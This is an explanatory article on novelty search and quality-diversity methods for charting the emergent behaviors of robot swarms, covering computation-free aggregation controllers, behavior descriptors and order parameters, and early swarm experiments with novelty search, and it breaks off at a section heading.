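# Novelty search and quality-diversity methods for mapping the behaviors of robot swarms

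## Robot swarms, controllers and the question of what a swarm can do

A robot swarm is a group of many robots that each act on local information from their own sensors, without central control. A robot's controller is the rule or network that turns its sensor readings into motion, and in the simplest swarms every robot runs the same one. As the robots move, they can form patterns that are not written into the program, such as a rotating ring or a tight cluster. Roboticists call these group-level patterns emergent behaviors. Researchers can seldom tell from the program which pattern will form, so they have built automated searches that simulate thousands of controllers and chart what the swarm does under each. Novelty search rewards a controller for behaving unlike those already seen. Quality-diversity search collects controllers that differ in behavior and each perform well.

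A computation-free robot has no memory and does no arithmetic; its sensor reading directly selects fixed wheel speeds. One example is a disc-shaped robot about 7 cm across, with two wheels that turn independently (differential drive). A sensor at the front reads 1 when another robot is straight ahead, at any distance, and 0 otherwise. The controller consists of four numbers, [vl0, vr0, vl1, vr1], which give the speeds of the left and right wheels when the sensor reads 0, then their speeds when it reads 1. Each number ranges from −1 (full speed backward) to 1 (full speed forward).

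In *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* (2014), Gauci, Chen and colleagues gave such robots the numbers [−0.7, −1, 1, −1]. With nothing ahead, both wheels turn backward, the right one faster, and the robot reverses in a circle with a radius of about 14.5 cm. With another robot ahead, the wheels turn in opposite directions and the robot spins on the spot. Across 30 experiments with 40 physical robots, 98.6% of the robots ended up in one cluster, even though neither motion looks suited to bringing robots together.

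### Three questions about rules and behaviors

Gauci and colleagues knew what they wanted, a gathered swarm, and looked for a rule that would deliver it. Most swarm engineering works this way. In 2016 Brown, Turner and colleagues, in *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities*, set that question beside two others:

1. Design: which rules produce a wanted behavior?
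2. Prediction: what behavior will a given set of rules produce?
3. Discovery: what behaviors can a given set of capabilities produce at all?

Four researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, ran a novelty search on robots with a single one-bit sensor. They judged that the discovery of swarm behaviors had received little attention and believed their approach to it was the first.

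Design and discovery both involve trying many controllers, but they differ in what counts as a result. Brown and colleagues point out that researchers searching for controllers that make robots gather had earlier found robots circling in an evenly spaced ring. Those researchers treated the ring as a local optimum, where the search gets stuck short of its goal, but it counts as a finding for anyone asking what the robots can do.

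### The discovery problem in symbols

The formal version starts from a robot's capability model, the triple (S, M, A). S is the robot's sensors, M is its memory and processing, and A is its actuators, the parts that move it or change its surroundings. For the robot above, S is one binary sensor, M is only the ability to switch between two stored pairs of speeds, and A is two wheels. The swarm's capability model, C, is the collection of the models of its N robots, which are all identical in a homogeneous swarm.

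The controller space, U(C), contains every controller that robots with those capabilities could run. Brown and colleagues used a tiny neural network with four weights. Its sensor input takes only two values, so the network can produce only two pairs of wheel speeds. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, write these four speeds directly as [vl0, vr0, vl1, vr1], which makes U(C) a four-dimensional cube with sides running from −1 to 1. Slightly richer hardware makes the space far larger. The Kilobot, a cheap and popular research robot, has a microprocessor with 32K of memory, and its controller space contains every program that fits.

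E is the environment: the size and shape of the arena, its walls, any obstacles. It belongs in the problem because some behaviors depend on it. Robots can slide along a wall only where there is a wall. B is the set of emergent behaviors. A map, Φ, ties these together:

Φ : U(C) × E → B

Φ maps a controller and an environment to the resulting behavior. The discovery problem is to find the image of Φ, the set of behaviors that at least one controller in U(C) produces in E. This requires less than a full description of Φ, because finding one controller that produces a behavior is enough to show that the behavior is in the image, without listing the others that produce it. Ruling a behavior out is only possible if one knows that no controller in U(C) produces it.

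### Why nobody can simply calculate the map

Gauci and colleagues could take the mathematical analysis only a short way, even though the controller has just four numbers and one bit of sensing.

With one moving robot and one that stands still, everything works. Let R be the radius of the moving robot's reversing circle, r the radius of the stationary robot, and d the distance from the center of the circle to the stationary robot. Each time the moving robot catches sight of the other it spins until the view clears, and the spin shifts the center of its circle. The new distance is

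d′ = √(d² − 4Rr)

so every sighting brings the circle closer. With the dimensions of their robot and a starting distance of 50 cm, ten sightings suffice, which takes less than a minute and a half. Once both robots move, the angle through which one turns depends on where the other has got to in the meantime. The resulting equation has no evident closed solution, and Gauci and colleagues solved it numerically. For larger groups, in which clusters of robots bump and shove, they could offer no rigorous analysis.

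Steinberg and Solovey (2025), in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, found that even the two-robot proof fails because it relies on a hidden assumption. Two robots can reverse around the same circle indefinitely without either coming into the other's line of sight. In 10,000 simulations from random starts, the 2014 controller failed to bring two robots together 4.24% of the time. Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021), in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation*, had already described a deadlock for four or more robots. If the robots are placed in pairs, back to back, each robot blocks its partner from reversing, so no pair ever moves.

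Steinberg and Solovey then proved that no four-number controller gathers the swarm in every case. They sorted these controllers into 36 types, according to how the robot moves in each of its two sensor states, and for every type they found a number of robots and a starting arrangement from which the swarm never gathers. For a class of controllers that includes the 2014 one, they also showed that an even number of robots, four or more, placed at random in a large enough space has a probability above zero of never gathering. That probability may be very small, and the proofs assume perfect sensors, no wheel slip and robots that cannot push each other, so they do not contradict the good results on physical robots. Still, answering this question took eleven years, for only one behavior and about the simplest robot anyone has proposed. A calculated map would require such answers for every behavior.

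The failures also show that the notation is imprecise. Φ returns one behavior for each controller and environment, but under the 2014 controller the same two robots in the same empty plane may gather or circle forever, depending on where they start. Either E has to include the starting positions, or Φ has to return several behaviors with their probabilities.

Trying every controller is the obvious alternative to calculation, and it has worked once for design. Gauci and colleagues found their controller by allowing each of the four speeds 21 values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This gave 194,481 controllers, and they ran each in 100 simulations of ten robots, more than 19 million runs in all. Halving the step would raise the number of controllers to 2.8 million. Adding a second binary sensor would give the robot four possible readings and eight speeds to set, and the original grid would grow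 to about 38 billion controllers. The grid search was also easier than discovery because it needed only one score per run, a measure of how dispersed the robots were, whereas a search for unknown behaviors has to recognize a pattern that nobody has specified.

Random sampling is inefficient because, as Mattson and Brown report, the controllers that lead to interesting group behavior form small clusters in the four-dimensional cube and are far outnumbered by those that lead to nothing much. Intuition is also an unreliable guide to where the clusters lie. For example, a natural rule for gathering is to turn on the spot until another robot appears and then drive straight at it. Steinberg and Solovey proved that this rule gathers two robots, but in the ten-robot grid search, driving straight toward a detected robot was sub-optimal, which Gauci and colleagues found somewhat counter-intuitive.

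### Evolutionary search

Most methods that chart swarm behavior rely on an evolutionary algorithm, which concentrates simulations where earlier ones looked promising. It starts with a population of candidates, such as a hundred random sets of four wheel speeds. A simulator runs each candidate, and the algorithm gives it a score, called its fitness. Selection makes high scorers more likely to become parents. Crossover combines pieces of two parents into a child, for instance by taking the speeds used when the sensor reads 0 from one parent and the speeds used when it reads 1 from the other. Mutation then changes some of the child's numbers at random. The children replace weaker candidates, and the cycle repeats for a set number of generations. An "individual" in the population is often a whole swarm rather than one robot. In *Environment induced emergence of collective behaviour in evolving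 swarms with limited sensing* (2022), each individual was a group of 14 robots sharing one controller. The simulator ran each group twice for ten minutes, and the lower of the two scores counted.

The results of such a search depend on the score. If fitness measures compactness, the population fills with controllers that make the robots gather. A search for new behaviors needs a score that rises with unfamiliarity. As Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) make explicit in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors*, such a search also has no direct access to the behavior space. The algorithm can choose a controller and simulate it to see the resulting behavior, but it cannot start from a behavior and look up a controller that produces it. Any behavior found in the simulator therefore belongs to the image of Φ as the simulator defines it, but a behavior that is never found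 may be impossible, or the search may have missed it.

### Why it matters before deployment

Few robot swarms are in practical use after decades of research. In *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2025) attribute this largely to the difficulty of predicting emergent behavior. They give the example of a robot that fails to boot or has a faulty wheel on the day of deployment. The operator must then decide whether to send out the remaining robots with the same controller. If the controller was tuned for one exact configuration, the operator has no way to tell from that tuning whether the smaller swarm will still behave as intended.

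Knowing what a swarm can do matters more when the swarm is a weapon. In *Forged at the Edge of Chaos* (2022), two US Air Force majors, Byrnes and Olson, proposed the category of "emergent function weapons", whose battlefield function exists only in the interaction of many devices. Writing in a personal capacity, they favored research into such weapons but conceded that performance becomes apparent only at runtime, in simulation or in the field, and that even a successful design is likely to fail in some environments. Military interest has since moved toward hardware. In August 2026, Trevithick's *Bradley Fighting Vehicle Lugging Load Of Swarming Ground Drones* reported US Army interest in armored vehicles that would release swarms of uncrewed ground vehicles for scouting and attack. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes an experiment by DARPA,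 the Pentagon's research agency, in which four ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats. Four vehicles are more a team than a swarm, and neither report establishes that the machines run on simple local rules of the kind that Brown and colleagues studied.

In systems like these, the unwanted behaviors matter at least as much as the wanted one. Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017), in *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, observe that it is hard to make a particular behavior emerge in a swarm and especially hard to prevent another from emerging. An assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, would have to cover both the wanted and the unwanted behaviors.

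### Many controllers or many situations

Φ has two inputs, the controller and the environment, and a search can vary either one. Behavior discovery varies the controller and keeps the environment fixed. Quality-diversity search has mostly done the same. According to *QED* (2020), a paper on fault-tolerant swarms, each of these algorithms uses a single operating environment to evaluate all the controllers in its archive, the stored record of what the search has found.

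Wei and colleagues did the reverse, fixing one flocking program for ten simulated robots and evolving the obstacles around them with the same cycle of selection, crossover and mutation. Each individual in their population was an arena layout, and layouts scored higher when the flock performed worse in them. Vega and colleagues also kept the control rule fixed, but varied the number of robots, their speed and turning rate, and the range and width of their sensors. Strictly speaking, this changes C rather than E, but an operator needs the program to handle both missing robots and unexpected walls.

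Much current work falls between the two approaches: it designs a controller for a task and then tests it in a few unfamiliar environments. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) compares controllers in three new simulated environments. In all three, a controller trained with the CEM algorithm earned higher average rewards than one trained with CMA-ES. This is useful evidence about those three environments, but the comparison does not search for environments in which the better controller fails.

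Which input to vary depends on what will stay fixed in use. If a swarm will always run the same program, its operator mainly needs to know how that program behaves across situations, and a catalog of what other programs could do helps only a little. If updates, retraining or tampering will change the program, the operator needs to know the range of behaviors the hardware allows. Varying both inputs at once quickly requires a very large number of runs. Testing each of the 194,481 controllers in the 2014 grid in only a hundred arenas would take more than 19 million runs, even without repeating any from a different start.

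## Turning collective behavior into numbers

A simulated run records every robot's position and velocity at every time step, which comes to 120,000 numbers for 30 robots and 1,000 steps. Comparing two records entry by entry does not work, because two swarms can form the same ring but have records that differ almost everywhere if one ring is slightly further to the left or its robots are in a different order. A search therefore needs a behavior descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarizes what the swarm did. The behavior space is the set of all values the descriptor can take, and the distance between two descriptors is a proxy for the difference between two behaviors. Novelty search uses that distance as its score, and quality-diversity search uses the descriptor to decide which controllers compete with each other.

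Researchers usually build hand-written descriptors by choosing a few formulas, computing them from the robots' positions and velocities at each time step, and averaging the results over a window of time. In their search, Brown and colleagues simulated 30 one-bit robots in a walled arena 50 robot diameters on a side and averaged five formulas over the last 100 steps.

### Five formulas and a worked example

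Let N be the number of robots, xᵢ and vᵢ the position and velocity of robot i, and μ the swarm's center of mass (the average position). R is the distance from the center of the arena to a corner, and d̄ is the robots' average distance from μ. Double bars mean the length of a vector. The cross product a × b of two vectors in the plane is the number a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. It is zero when the vectors are parallel and largest in magnitude when they are at right angles, and its sign gives the direction of turning.

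| Feature | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | (1/N) Σ ‖vᵢ‖ | How fast the robots move |
| Scatter | (1/(R²N)) Σ ‖xᵢ − μ‖² | How far they spread from the center of mass |
| Radial variance | (1/(R²N)) Σ (‖xᵢ − μ‖ − d̄)² | How unequal their distances from it are |
| Angular momentum | (1/(RN)) Σ vᵢ × (xᵢ − μ) | Circling, with distant robots counting for more |
| Group rotation | (1/N) Σ vᵢ × (xᵢ − μ)/‖xᵢ − μ‖ | Circling, with every distance counting alike |

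Dividing by R or R² makes the values comparable between arenas of different sizes. Brown and colleagues found that the last two features were highly correlated across the 8,020 runs in their archive, although each captured some information the other didn't. A difference in circling therefore counts almost twice in the usual straight-line distance.

When Mattson and Brown restated the five features in 2023, they printed the formula for group rotation with an extra division by R. In a 50 × 50 arena, that would shrink the feature about 35-fold, so group rotation would have almost no effect on a search that used the printed formula.

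For example, suppose four robots are 10 units from the center of that arena, to the east, north, west and south, all circling counterclockwise at speed 1. R² is 25² + 25² = 1250, so R is about 35.4. Average speed is 1. Scatter is 100/1250 = 0.08. Radial variance is 0 because all four distances are equal. Angular momentum is -10/35.4, or about -0.28, and group rotation is -1. Both are negative because these formulas give counterclockwise motion a minus sign.

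If any two of the robots turn around, two contributions to the circling features are positive and two are negative, so angular momentum and group rotation both fall to 0. The other three features stay the same. If the two robots are neighbors, such as west and south, the north and west robots drive toward each other, the other two follow, and all four bunch up in the northwest. If they are opposite each other, such as north and south, the swarm splits into two pairs that meet in the northeast and the southwest. Anyone watching would call these different patterns, but both have the descriptor (1, 0.08, 0, 0, 0) at the moment of reversal.

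Averaging over a window helps here. As the first swarm bunches up, its center of mass moves northwest, and scatter falls to about 0.06 by the time the leading pair meets. In the second swarm, scatter stays at 0.08 until the pairs meet. But averaging can also give different behaviors the same value. A swarm that circles clockwise for half the window and counterclockwise for the other half has an average rotation of 0, the same as a swarm that never circles.

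### Order parameters from the study of flocks and schools

Physicists and biologists had been describing moving groups with a few numbers, which they call order parameters, well before roboticists needed descriptors. The two most common are polarization, P, and rotation or milling order, M. *Dynamical order and many-body correlations in zebrafish* gives them in their standard form:

P = (1/N) ‖Σ v̂ᵢ‖

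M = (1/N) ‖Σ v̂ᵢ × r̂ᵢ‖

Here v̂ᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the individual's direction of travel, and r̂ᵢ is an arrow of length 1 from the group's center toward the individual. P is 1 when all individuals head the same way, and M is 1 when they all circle the center in the same direction.

Tunstrøm, Katz and colleagues (2013) used these two numbers in *Collective States, Multistability and Transitional Behavior in Schooling Fish* to describe groups of 30 to 300 golden shiners in a shallow tank. A polarized school has high P and low M, a milling school has low P and high M, and a disordered school is low on both. They also pointed out that P and M omit other properties of the group, including its density, speed and distance from the tank wall.

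Brown and colleagues adapted their group rotation measure from Tunstrøm and colleagues, with two changes. They kept each robot's speed in the formula, so a slow ring scores lower than a fast one. They also kept the sign, so a clockwise ring and its counterclockwise mirror image lie as far apart as the feature allows, and a search that rewards novelty favors collecting both. Tunstrøm and colleagues' version gives the two rings the same score. Neither choice is wrong, but they lead to different counts of a swarm's behaviors.

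Polarization separates the two reversed patterns in the worked example. When neighboring robots turn around, two robots head north and two head west, which gives P of about 0.71. When opposite robots turn around, the four headings cancel and P is 0. Six numbers are still too few to distinguish every pattern. If all four robots drive straight outward, speed is 1, scatter is 0.08, and radial variance, both circling features and P are all 0, the same values as when the opposite pair is reversed.

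This gap has also appeared on physical robots. In *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026) ran a behavior called Fireworks, in which the group repeatedly contracts and expands, on tabletop robots, caged drones and human-sized machines. Neither P nor M rose above chance level. The team added a radial index, ψ, the average of cos 2α, where α is the angle between a robot's heading and the outward direction. It is +1 for motion straight in or out and −1 for motion around the center. Doubling the angle gives inward and outward motion the same value, so the two phases don't cancel, but ψ can't distinguish a swarm that is contracting from one that is flying apart. The index was above the chance range in eight of nine Fireworks recordings and below it in all eight recordings of robots circling.

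Order parameters are unreliable in small groups. For example, six robots pointing in random directions have an average polarization of about 0.37, which looks like partial alignment. Imran and colleagues therefore estimated the range of values expected by chance. They made 200 copies of each recording, keeping every robot's positions but shifting its velocities in time and rotating them.

Robots that barely move cause a different problem, since they have no heading to average. In one behavior, the tabletop robots held their spacing so steadily that none moved fast enough to have a heading in 78–83% of time steps. Imran and colleagues left P and M undefined rather than enter zeros. *Bugs with Features* (2025), a study of collective motion with faulty robots, instead excludes robots that have stopped or slowed from the calculation. This suits its aim of showing that the healthy robots stay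 aligned, but a score near 1 then does not indicate how many robots have failed.

The same name can refer to different measures. *Noise-induced collective memory in schooling fish* defines milling order by dividing each individual's contribution by the magnitude of that contribution, leaving only the direction of rotation. If every robot drives almost straight outward with a slight drift to the left, the standard formula gives a value near 0, while this one gives 1.

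### Descriptors for one task and descriptors for any task

When a swarm has a specific task, researchers usually design features for that task. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) uses average speed, average distance to the swarm's center, and a coverage feature that divides the arena into a 4 × 4 grid and measures how long each tile has gone unvisited. Two more features record how the robots travel between colored patches on the floor, so they are useful only in arenas that have such patches.

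Combining features can distinguish behaviors that a single feature would confuse. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) tried two features for a gathering task, the average distance to the center of mass and the number of clusters, separately and together. The combination led to marginally better solutions than either feature alone, which they attributed to less confusion between behaviors. They noted that the larger behavior space required no extra search effort because the two features are closely related (a swarm in many clusters is necessarily spread out).

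Writing features by hand takes work and builds in the experimenter's guess about what will matter. In *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, Gomes and Christensen (2013) proposed two descriptors that need no knowledge of the task, because they use only the robots' sensor readings and motor outputs.

The first, sampled average state, divides the run into W time windows. For each sensor and motor, it records the average value over all robots and steps in the window. With a dozen sensor and motor values per robot and 50 windows, the descriptor has 600 numbers. The distance between two runs is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers.

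The second, combined state count, rounds every sensor and motor value to a few levels, such as low, medium and high. Each combination of levels is a state, and the descriptor counts how much time the robots spent in each state, regardless of which robot it was. A dozen values at three levels allow 531,441 states. In preliminary runs, however, the robots spent 99% of their time in a tenth of the states they visited, so Gomes and Christensen dropped any state that took up less than 1% of the time. The distance between two runs is the sum of the differences in counts divided by the sum of all counts. It is 0 for identical counts and 1 when the runs share no state.

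They tested both descriptors on seven robots that had to gather and on three robots that had to share one charging station, with ten evolutionary runs per method. The searches weighted novelty at 70% and task performance at 30%. In the gathering task, the hand-written descriptor ended up significantly better than combined state count but no better than sampled average state. In the charging task, the hand-written descriptor did best, but the strongest generic version, sampled average state with 50 windows, was not significantly worse. Using 50 windows also beat using one, perhaps because the robots must first find the station and then take turns, and a single average over the whole run erases the order of events.

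Gomes and Christensen describe weaknesses in both descriptors. If half the robots do one job and half do another, sampled average state gives an average that matches neither group. Combined state count distinguishes poorly between runs that have few states in common, because the distance between two runs that share no states is always 1, however similar those states are. It has a further problem with computation-free robots. Under a given controller, such a robot has only two combinations of sensor reading and wheel speeds, so the state count reduces to one number, the share of time in which the robots see each other. Most of the distance between two runs would then reflect the difference between their controllers, which is already known, and little would reflect the group's behavior.

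*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) describes a partly automatic method. The experimenter lists the groups of things in the task, such as robots, a gate and walls, and the properties of each that can change. A fixed procedure then computes the size of each group, the average of each property, and the average distances within and between groups. It stores each feature's mean over the run and its final value, along with the length of the run, so ten features become 21 numbers.

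The procedure rescales the features so that none dominates merely because of its units. It can also give more weight to features that are statistically informative about task performance. In tests on escaping through a closing gate, sharing a charging station and hunting prey, the hand-written descriptors led to slightly better scores on the first two tasks (p = 0.013 and p = 0.025), but Gomes and colleagues saw no clear difference when they watched the best controllers. The hand-written descriptor for the gate task left out the most informative feature, which was whether the gate was closing at the end. Weighting the features changed the scores significantly only in the charging task.

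The weights are less useful for mapping behavior because they depend on a measure of success, which an open-ended search lacks. They may even hinder the mapping. In the charging task, the unweighted version devoted significant effort to a region of the behavior space that every other method explored little.

These tests all measured whether a descriptor helps a search find good solutions, which is a weaker requirement than distinguishing different behaviors. *How Swarms Differ* (Jesus and Kuckling, 2026) tested the stronger requirement by simulating two models of flocking, two kinds of random walk, gathering and dispersal, and comparing them using four published feature sets and four measures of similarity. With one set of eight features and cosine similarity, on which 1 means identical, gathering and dispersal scored 0.86 despite being opposites, while the two flocking models scored 0.83.

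Switching to combined state count fixed part of the problem, and the same eight features then clearly separated flocking from gathering. But when Jesus and Kuckling applied combined state count to the raw positions and velocities, gathering and dispersal were only 0.02 apart, and the flocking models were 0.08 apart. They concluded that the choice of measure affects the scores at least as much as the behaviors do.

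They also trained classifiers to identify the behavior from half a second of motion. The best feature set reached 49% accuracy on new samples and the worst reached 35%. Random guessing among the six behaviors would give about 17%. A longer window might have raised the scores, but more training data probably would not have helped, because many of the samples the classifiers confused were close together in the feature space.

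### Whether the observer decides what is emergent

A descriptor places a run in behavior space but doesn't show whether the pattern there is emergent. *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level* (Ryan, 2006) defines an emergent property as one that is present in a large-scale description of a system but absent from a small-scale one. A description can be larger in scale because it has a broader scope, covering more components or a longer time, or because it has a coarser resolution, distinguishing fewer configurations. If only the resolution differs, the property was already in the detailed description but hard to spot, so Ryan attributes its apparent emergence to the limits of the observer. If the property appears only when the scope widens, no smaller part of the system has it. A ring of robots is an example, since no single robot is a ring.

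Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that scope and resolution are not enough, because the verdict also depends on what the observer knows about the mechanism. In their example, six agents travel around a circle in unison, and four different mechanisms could produce the same motion:

- The six are parts of one rigid wheel, so there is no emergence.
- They are separate objects that do not react to each other and drift in the same current. This is emergence only in a nominal sense.
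- Each one turns one way when its sensor detects another agent and the other way when it does not. This is what they call weak emergence, and it is the only case of the four that they count as a swarm.
- Each one runs a program written to form a circle and keep its distance from its neighbors. They class this as weak emergence too, but not as a swarm, because the agents work toward the shape.

The four cases do not differ in motion, so any descriptor computed from positions and velocities has the same value in all of them, and no better formula would change that. Someone watching a stranger's drones therefore cannot tell from their paths alone which case applies.

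The argument is weaker for behavior discovery, where the researchers wrote the simulator and know that every robot acts on its own sensor. Mattson and Brown, for example, use this knowledge to filter out controllers under which a robot hardly changes its motion when it senses another, because they consider such controllers unlikely to yield a collective pattern. The boundary between one behavior and the next is still subjective, and Brown and colleagues concede that there may never be an objective way to draw it.

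For an operator, the mechanism behind a behavior matters more than the behavior's label. Vega and Nowzari observe that systems that look alike in controlled conditions can have vastly different properties when disturbed. A ring held together by sensing may close up or collapse when one robot fails, whereas objects drifting in a current would continue as before. A descriptor computed from undisturbed runs does not capture this difference.

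### What a search cannot look for

If two behaviors have the same descriptor, the distance between them is zero, so novelty search does not reward finding the second. MAP-Elites keeps one controller per region of behavior space, so it discards one of the two. A search may still find both by chance. Brown and colleagues stored every controller they evaluated, so their archive could contain patterns that nobody has noticed. But nothing guides the search toward more of them, and sorting the archive by descriptor will not reveal them.

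The formulas for a hand-written descriptor show what it fails to capture. All five of Brown and colleagues' features are relative to the center of mass or ignore position altogether, so a swarm in the middle of the arena and the same swarm pressed into a corner get identical values. Two tight, stationary clusters also get the same values as a stationary ring of robots at the same distance from the center. Vega and colleagues had a similar problem with scatter, which cannot distinguish evenly spaced robots from other kinds of dispersal, so they added a measure of how much the distance to the nearest neighbor varies. Averaging over time also hides rhythm, because a pulsing swarm has the same average scatter over a full cycle as a steady swarm of intermediate size.

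Swarm-level averages reveal little about individual robots. If one robot in 30 stops while the rest drive at speed 1, the average speed drops from 1 to 0.97, the same figure as for a swarm whose members are all slightly slow. The averages also leave out everything except motion unless someone records it, a point Mattson and Brown make about wireless messages.

Many searches average descriptors over repeated runs to reduce noise, but this hides differences between the runs. If a controller gathers the swarm in half its runs and scatters it in the other half, the average describes a half-scattered swarm that never occurred. *AutoQD* (2025), a method that derives descriptors automatically, treats a descriptor as stable if separate runs of one controller give nearly the same values, so that a few runs are enough for a good estimate.

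Adding more features only partly solves the problem. Gomes and colleagues warn that a search can perform poorly in a very large behavior space or one with irrelevant dimensions, because it explores differences that nobody cares about. Instead of formulas, Mattson and Brown use an embedding, a descriptor produced by a trained neural network, but their network receives only a small image of the robots' final paths, so the descriptor can't capture anything the image omits. An operator worried about a particular hazard needs a feature that changes when the hazard occurs. To detect one robot leaving the group, that feature could be the largest distance from the center instead of the average. To detect the whole swarm drifting toward a road, it could be the smallest distance between any robot and the road's edge.

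## Novelty search and how it compares with searching for a goal

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008 as a way to solve problems, even though it ignores how well a controller does any task. They argued that on some problems, rewarding progress toward a goal keeps a search from reaching it. Researchers only later used novelty search to map what swarms can do.

### Deception

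A search guided by fitness can reach a solution only if the intermediate controllers outscore their rivals. When they score worse, the fitness function is deceptive. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but doesn't free them, and a person has to push them together first to escape.

The main test put a simulated robot in a maze, with six distance sensors and four sensors that show the direction of the goal. The closer the robot is to the goal when time runs out, the higher its fitness. In the harder of two mazes, dead ends run toward the goal, while the real route passes through places where fitness is much lower. A controller that drives the robot into a dead end outscores one that gets it partway along the real route, so selection tends to eliminate the second controller.

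### The algorithm, step by step

Novelty search needs only one change to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, which is to put novelty in the place of fitness. Each generation then runs as follows:

1. Simulate every controller in the population.
2. Compute the behavior descriptor for each one.
3. Find the k nearest descriptors among the current population and the archive, and take the mean of the k distances. This is the novelty score.
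4. Select parents by this score and breed the next generation.
5. Add some of the new behaviors to the archive.

In symbols, the novelty of a behavior x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbors.

Suppose the descriptor is a single number, the archive holds the values 0, 1, 2 and 10, k is 2, and we ignore the rest of the population. A candidate at 1.5 scores 0.5, because its nearest neighbors, 1 and 2, are both 0.5 away. A candidate at 6 scores 4, because its nearest neighbors, 2 and 10, are both 4 away. The candidate at 6 is more likely to be selected as a parent, even if the task needs a value of 1.5.

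Once 6 enters the archive, a later candidate at 6.5 scores 2 instead of 4, because it now has a neighbor only 0.5 away. The reward for a region falls as the search visits it, which pushes the population elsewhere. A candidate at 30 would score 22, so if behavior space has no limits, a search can keep getting high scores by moving outward forever.

In the maze, the descriptor was the robot's final position. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. Fitness-based search solved it in 3, no better than selecting parents at random, which solved it in 4. Novelty search and fitness-based search both always solved the easier maze, but fitness-based search needed about three times as many evaluations.

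The settings of novelty search matter less than one might expect. In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (2015), Gomes, Mariano and Christensen tested it on six mazes, with 180 runs for each combination of settings. With every type of archive, setting k, the number of nearest neighbors used to measure novelty, to 15 was either the best choice or not significantly worse than the best. An archive of randomly chosen behaviors led to more even exploration than an archive of the most novel ones. Using no archive also worked reasonably well if k was small. The worst choice was to use no archive and measure novelty as the average distance to the whole population.

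### The first swarm experiments

In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen compared novelty search with fitness-based evolution on two simulated tasks, with 30 runs per method. As far as they knew, it was the first work to apply novelty search to swarms. The robots were far more capable than computation-free ones, because each had at least 17 sensor inputs and a neural network that could include feedback loops, which give it a memory. The NEAT algorithm (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) evolved the networks, starting with small ones and adding neurons and connections over the generations.

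In the first task, seven robots had to gather in a walled arena 3 m on a side. They could detect each other only within 25 cm and started at least 50 cm apart. Fitness depended on their average distance from the center of mass at the end. The novelty searches compared behaviors using that distance, the number of clusters, or both. Sampling every five seconds gave descriptors of 50 numbers for one measure or 100 for both.

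When novelty search used both features, its best controllers were about as good as those from fitness-based evolution, but they were significantly worse when it used the cluster count alone. Novelty search was ahead from about generation 5 to generation 40 because fitness-based evolution spent that time on controllers that did nothing useful. Around 40% of the controllers that fitness-based evolution tried fell into two types of behavior with no gathering, compared with 10% for novelty search on the distance descriptor. Robots that stand still or wander at random can score well early in a run because they avoid spreading out.

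The methods also found different ways to gather. With the typical controller from fitness-based evolution, the robots drove in large circles, stopped when they met and later left clusters that stayed small. Novelty search often found this behavior too, but with the distance descriptor it commonly found controllers that used the walls. With one of these, each robot drove straight until it hit a wall, then waited or followed the wall, and stopped when it met another robot. With another, the robots followed the wall, then curved away through the middle of the arena, where they formed a loose cluster.

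Fitness-based evolution had little chance of finding the wall strategies, because robots that head for the walls usually end up far apart. Until they also learn to meet there, they score worse than robots that stay put. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen found no earlier report of evolved robots gathering this way, although cockroaches do it. With the cluster count as the descriptor, novelty search found fewer wall strategies and more in which robots followed one another, sometimes joining into a single moving line.

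### A charging station for one

The second task was harder. Five robots shared a charging station with room for one. Each robot started with 1,000 units of energy and used 5 units per second with its motors off and 10 units per second at full speed. Each run lasted 250 seconds, so even a robot that never moved would run out of energy after 200 seconds unless it recharged. The fitness score gave 90% of its weight to the share of robots that still had energy at the end and 10% to the robots' average energy.

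Fitness-based evolution came close to the maximum score in 10 of 30 runs, but in another 10 it never produced a controller that consistently kept even one robot alive. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen identified two behaviors in which evolution got stuck. In one, the first robot to find the station stayed there until the end while the others died. In the other, the robots saved energy by hardly moving, which raised their fitness slightly but kept them from finding the station.

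Novelty search with a two-number descriptor avoided both traps, and its best controllers consistently kept four or five robots alive. Its networks were also simpler. The simplest network to reach a fitness of 0.90 had on average about 27 more neurons and connections than the starting network with novelty search, compared with 39 more with fitness-based evolution. In the gathering task, novelty search's networks were only slightly simpler.

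The two numbers in that descriptor, the share of survivors and the average energy of the living robots, are essentially the ingredients of the fitness function. The search had no goal, but the experimenters had chosen which differences mattered. When they added the robots' average speed and their distance from the station, the scores fell significantly. Robots can easily differ in speed and distance while all of them die, and novelty search rewarded those differences. In almost every region of behavior space that it explored, at most one robot survived.

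The number of dimensions alone does not explain the failure. The gathering descriptor had 100 numbers, and Lehman and Stanley extended their maze descriptor to 400 without a significant loss. In both cases, the numbers were closely related to each other and to the task. Building the descriptor from the score is not always safe either. When Lehman and Stanley used fitness as the descriptor, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different places can be equally far from the goal.

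The one advantage of the longer charging descriptor was that it led more often to an energy-saving strategy in which robots charged, moved a short way off and then waited almost motionless. The two-number descriptor often did not separate this strategy from the others because it ignored speed.

### Mixing novelty with fitness
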